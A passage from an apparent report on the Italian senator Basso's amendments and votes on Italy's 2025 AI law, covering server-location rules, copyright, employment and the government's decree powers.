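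The September 2025 law followed the government's design. The PD's deputies still listed a single, independent authority among the things the law lacked (Deputati PD).

### Severe and catastrophic risks

Neither bill mentions AI systems escaping human control, helping someone build a biological weapon or causing some other catastrophe. In the introduction to S. 1066, the senators discuss only privacy, reliability, bias, access and the need to keep people involved in decisions. The closest thing to a safety rule is in the article on trials. If a test revealed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company would have to remove the risk at once or stop developing and testing the system until it had.

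In the introduction to S. 1245, Basso and colleagues say that using AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance raises grave concerns for global security and human rights, and they call for international rules. None of the bill's articles deals with either use. The authority would concentrate on systems that pose significant risks to health, safety and equal treatment. It could use its emergency powers against a more dangerous system, but would have no specific duty to look for one. Its reach would be limited in any case, because the AI Act gives the European Commission, through its AI Office, the main powers over the most capable general-purpose models.

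## Amendments and votes on the government's AI law

The government's AI bill, S. 1146, reached the Senate on 20 May 2024. The 8th Committee, where Basso is vice-chair, examined it together with the 10th, which covers health and labour. The Senate approved it on 20 March 2025. The Chamber passed an amended version on 25 June by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions. Because the text had changed, the bill had to return to the Senate, which gave final approval on 17 September.

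The bill sat idle for most of its first ten months. Senators explained their amendments at two sittings in November 2024, one of 50 minutes and one of 15, according to Senate minutes. The committees next took up the bill on 11 March 2025, when the two rapporteurs presented thirteen amendments of their own. Other senators had until 10 a.m. the next day to propose changes to them. The full Senate began its debate eight days later.

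### What the law contains

The law works alongside the EU AI Act and adds little for the companies that develop AI. One clause rules out any new obligations on AI systems and general-purpose models beyond the European ones. Most of the rest concerns how people in Italy may use the technology. The rapporteurs, Gianni Rosa of Fratelli d'Italia and Tilde Minasi of the Lega, went through the bill article by article in Senato della Repubblica's *287a Seduta pubblica Resoconto stenografico* (2025), the transcript of the March debate. These are the main provisions:

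- Doctors keep the final say on diagnosis and treatment, and patients have a right to know when AI is involved.
- Officials remain responsible for every decision they take with the help of AI. Lawyers and other professionals may use it only to support their own work and must tell their clients.
- Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI.
- Anyone who spreads AI-made images or video of a person without consent risks one to five years in prison. Using AI to commit other crimes can lead to a heavier sentence.
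- The state may invest up to a billion euros in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecommunications.
- The government has twelve months to adapt Italian law to the AI Act by decree.

National security work by the intelligence services, the armed forces and the cybersecurity agency falls outside the law.

### Amendment 1.4 and the billion euros

On 20 November 2024, Basso presented amendment 1.4 in committee. It would have replaced the sentence in article 1 stating that the law "guarantees oversight" of AI's economic and social risks and of its effect on fundamental rights. Under the new wording, the law would have promoted AI with respect for individual rights and freedoms, "taking account of the level of risk" to them. Basso said the amendment would make the law's purposes clearer and align them with the European rules, which become stricter as a system's risk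 rises.

The Justice Committee suggested almost the same change that day, in an opinion published by Senato della Repubblica. Minasi still opposed the amendment in March, and Alessio Butti, an under-secretary in the prime minister's office, agreed with her. The minutes don't record either's reasons. The PD tried again on the floor, but the original sentence remained. Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) lists Basso as the second signatory this time, after his colleague Alfredo Bazoli.

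The PD lost little here, because another paragraph of article 1 already ties the interpretation of the law to the AI Act, including its levels of risk. Amendment 1.4 would also have removed the promise to oversee economic and social risks, which was odd for a party that repeatedly complained that the bill neglected workers.

Basso also wanted to reserve the billion euros for AI alone. He argued that other countries were spending so much that Italy should concentrate its money on AI and fund cybersecurity and quantum computing separately. In the bill that reached the floor, the money still covered all three fields, as well as telecommunications. He also proposed two more funds, one to bring AI applications into use and one to improve workers' skills, much like those in S. 1066. The Budget Committee objected to both under the constitutional rule that new spending must have a source of funding,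 which made the original versions inadmissible.

Basso made some progress on the law's general principles. He accepted Minasi's offer to reword his amendment 3.1, which usually means that the majority will vote for the new text.

### Amendment 3.5 on employment

In March 2025 Basso proposed that the use of AI "must take account of the effects on employment levels", to respect article 35 of the constitution. Article 35 protects work in all its forms and requires the state to provide for workers' training. Minasi and Butti had already opposed the amendment in committee, and the Senate approved the bill without it.

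He presented the same words again in July, as amendment 3.5, when the bill came back from the Chamber. This time the committees' chair ruled the amendment inadmissible, so nobody voted on it. The record of outcomes in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) shows that all eight amendments to article 3 with Basso as first signatory were ruled inadmissible, including one that repeated the rules on digital copies of people from S. 1066. There is no reason in the record, but the Senate's rules allow it to reopen only what the Chamber has changed. The Chamber had added a clause on democratic debate to that paragraph and nothing on jobs, so Basso probably did not expect a vote.

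Amendment 3.5 would have done little to protect jobs, because it did not specify who had to take account of employment, how they had to do it, or what would happen if they didn't. A company that replaced twenty clerks with software could have complied by noting that it had considered the effect on them.

Susanna Camusso, a PD senator and former leader of the CGIL union, made the fuller argument about work. She told the Senate in March that AI would change how everyone worked, so counting the jobs it would create or destroy missed the point. She wanted unions to have a say in that change, and warned that hiring software could learn to reject union members. Butti answered in July that the bill was only a starting point and that the government would deal with work and welfare in later measures.

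### The dispute over servers

During the Senate's first reading, senators added a rule that AI systems for public use had to run on servers in Italy, to guarantee "the sovereignty and security of citizens' sensitive data". The only exception was for systems used abroad in military operations. The rule appears in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), which prints the Senate's and the Chamber's versions side by side.

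The rule was very broad. It would have required a server in Italy for a town council's chatbot about rubbish collection as well as for a ministry's tax records. A supplier running the chatbot from a data centre in Ireland would have had to move it or lose the contract. But the rule covered only the server's location, not who could read the data or how it was transmitted, so an American company could have complied by using a data centre in Milan.

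Basso and his colleague Antonio Nicita proposed amendment 6.301, which would have applied the rule only to systems that handled strategic data. Any such data sent by satellite would have had to use European or Italian satellites and infrastructure under exclusive national control. Three senators from Fratelli d'Italia also proposed limiting the rule to strategic data, in matters of national security. The Senate argued about this for several hours, according to Basso, and kept the broad version.

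Basso himself later presented the best case against that version in an order of the day, a motion attached to a bill that asks the government to do something without changing the text. According to the preamble, the rule would have forced every supplier of public AI services to move to Italian data centres, at a cost that could have put many small companies in difficulty. Public offices would also have had fewer products to choose from. A 2018 EU regulation was another obstacle because it bars member states from requiring companies to keep non-personal data inside the country, except for reasons of public security.

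Supporters of the rule also had a reasonable argument. Tino Magni of the Greens and Left Alliance admitted that servers in Italy did not offer complete protection, but said they at least made it possible to control the data. A foreign government would also find it harder to seize or cut off a server in Rome than one on its own territory.

The Chamber deleted the rule. Back in the joint committees on 16 July, Basso said the deletion showed that the opposition had been right to ask for changes at the first reading. He said that the majority had refused to discuss those changes and had then changed the same provisions in the Chamber, and that even strategic data could now leave the country. Butti replied that the deletion had made the text clearer and that every group in the Chamber had supported it, according to the minutes from the Senato della Repubblica.

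Butti's second point is awkward for Basso, who blamed the majority for the deletion, because the PD's deputies had also supported it. In Partito Democratico's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a briefing issued on the day of the Chamber's vote, they took credit for the deletion and called the rule a generic obligation that guaranteed neither transparency nor security. They added that the government should have replaced it with better protection, so the party agreed with Basso about strategic data.

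The deletion shows that the Senate's rule was bad, but not that Basso's narrower rule was right, since the Chamber did not adopt that either. His complaint about method is stronger on other articles. In March he had asked for article 5 to mention support for an economy made up especially of micro, small and medium-sized firms. The Senate left this out, but the Chamber added it in nearly the same words. The Chamber also moved towards his amendment on parental consent by extending such consent to the processing of a child's personal data and citing the European privacy rules.

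Basso raised the issue of the servers again on 17 September, in the debate recorded in Senato della Repubblica's *342a Seduta pubblica Resoconto stenografico* (2025). He read out remarks from the first reading by Lucio Malan, who leads Fratelli d'Italia's senators. Malan had defended the broad rule as a deliberate choice and as proof that senators could vote as they thought right. Basso pointed out that the same majority was about to approve a text without any such rule, and asked whether they could keep it "at least for strategic, sensitive data".

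Basso exaggerated when he added that the bill now contained no guarantee. It no longer imposed an obligation, but article 5 still encouraged public buyers to prefer suppliers that kept strategic data in Italy. In March he had tried to loosen that preference so that a data centre anywhere in the EU would count, which is hard to reconcile with his demand in amendment 6.301 that systems handling such data run in Italy.

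His order of the day, G6.100, was also much weaker than his speech. It asked the government to consider ensuring that public AI systems "can" run on servers in Italy for reasons of public order or security. They already could, because deleting the obligation to use servers in Italy did not forbid their use. Rosa and Butti opposed the order without giving reasons. Three other opposition groups added their names to it, but too few senators backed Basso's request for an electronic vote, and the Senate rejected the order.

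### Copyright and order of the day G3.100

Earlier that afternoon the Senate had rejected another of Basso's orders of the day, G3.100, on copyright. According to its preamble, in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), AI companies, "mostly foreign multinationals", have systematically plundered protected works online and then compete with the people whose work they took. The preamble describes Italy, with its artistic heritage, as "sitting on a pot of gold".

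The order asked the government, when writing its decrees, to consider making AI companies publish a complete list of the protected works in their training data. It also asked the government to protect actors, dubbers, illustrators and other creative workers from unfair contract clauses. An actor might, for instance, sign away the right to reuse a recorded voice without realising that a company could train software on it.

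Rosa and Butti also opposed this order without giving reasons. Senators from the Five Star Movement, the Greens and Left Alliance and the Autonomies group asked to sign it. Nicita spoke in favour of it and said that researchers were working on watermarks to trace which works a model had used, so that the authors could be paid. Basso insisted on a vote, which he lost.

The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Requiring a complete list would go further, and the Italian law rules out new obligations beyond the European ones, a clause the PD's deputies had listed among their own successes. Nobody on the government's side made this objection, though it was a good one.

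The language about plunder is also misleading about what Basso proposed. One of his inadmissible amendments from July would have let companies train AI on protected works without consent, for research, technological development and innovation. If they then sold a product to which those works had contributed, they would have had to add a watermark naming each work and its share in the product's value, and make the authors a fair offer of payment. This is a compromise between banning such training and leaving it unrestricted, but it depends on measuring how much one novel contributed to the output of a model trained on millions of texts, which is extremely difficult.

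### The party's case and the final vote

Basso also lost on a smaller matter. The Chamber had created a committee of ministers to coordinate the bodies and foundations working on AI, and he wanted to add the ministers of labour, culture, education and defence, with a separate amendment for each. The presiding senator put only the amendments' shared opening words to the vote. The Senate rejected those words, so all four amendments fell.

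The PD's main complaint about the bill as a whole was about money. The deputies' briefing describes the bill as essentially cost-neutral and contrasts it with the 100 billion euros that France had made available. Nicita said that even the billion for investment came from funds set aside under earlier parliaments. Camusso cited figures showing that only 4.7 per cent of Italian firms with more than ten employees were investing in AI, and blamed a lack of training. Licia Ronzulli of Forza Italia replied that Japan, with twice Italy's population and about twice its economy, had also put in a billion.

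The PD had voted against the bill in the Chamber, and the Senate had since rejected everything Basso put to a vote. On 17 September, he took the floor to explain the PD's position before the final vote.

### His warnings about AI and the decrees

Basso's own warnings are mostly about AI that deceives people. In November 2024 he proposed compulsory labels even on AI-generated scenes in fiction, because children might imitate things that looked real. In July 2025 he asked the government to make online platforms flag AI-generated content, with special rules around elections. His amendments that month were less consistent, since one would have required a label on everything made with AI and another would have exempted obviously creative or satirical works.

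He also wanted professionals to state in detail which AI system they had used and how its makers had trained it. An accountant using a commercial chatbot could name the product but would have no way of knowing how the company trained it.

The infrastructure report of 2026 and his planned talk to managers in Genoa dealt with more practical limits.

In November 2024, before the law passed, Basso proposed deleting the article that gave the government power to legislate on AI by decree. His main objection was that the bill set out detailed rules but also let ministers rewrite them later. If the article stayed, he wanted the judges' governing council, the highest court of appeal and the national bar council to give an opinion on any decree about AI in the courts. The committees kept the article and added a further power, over the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI.
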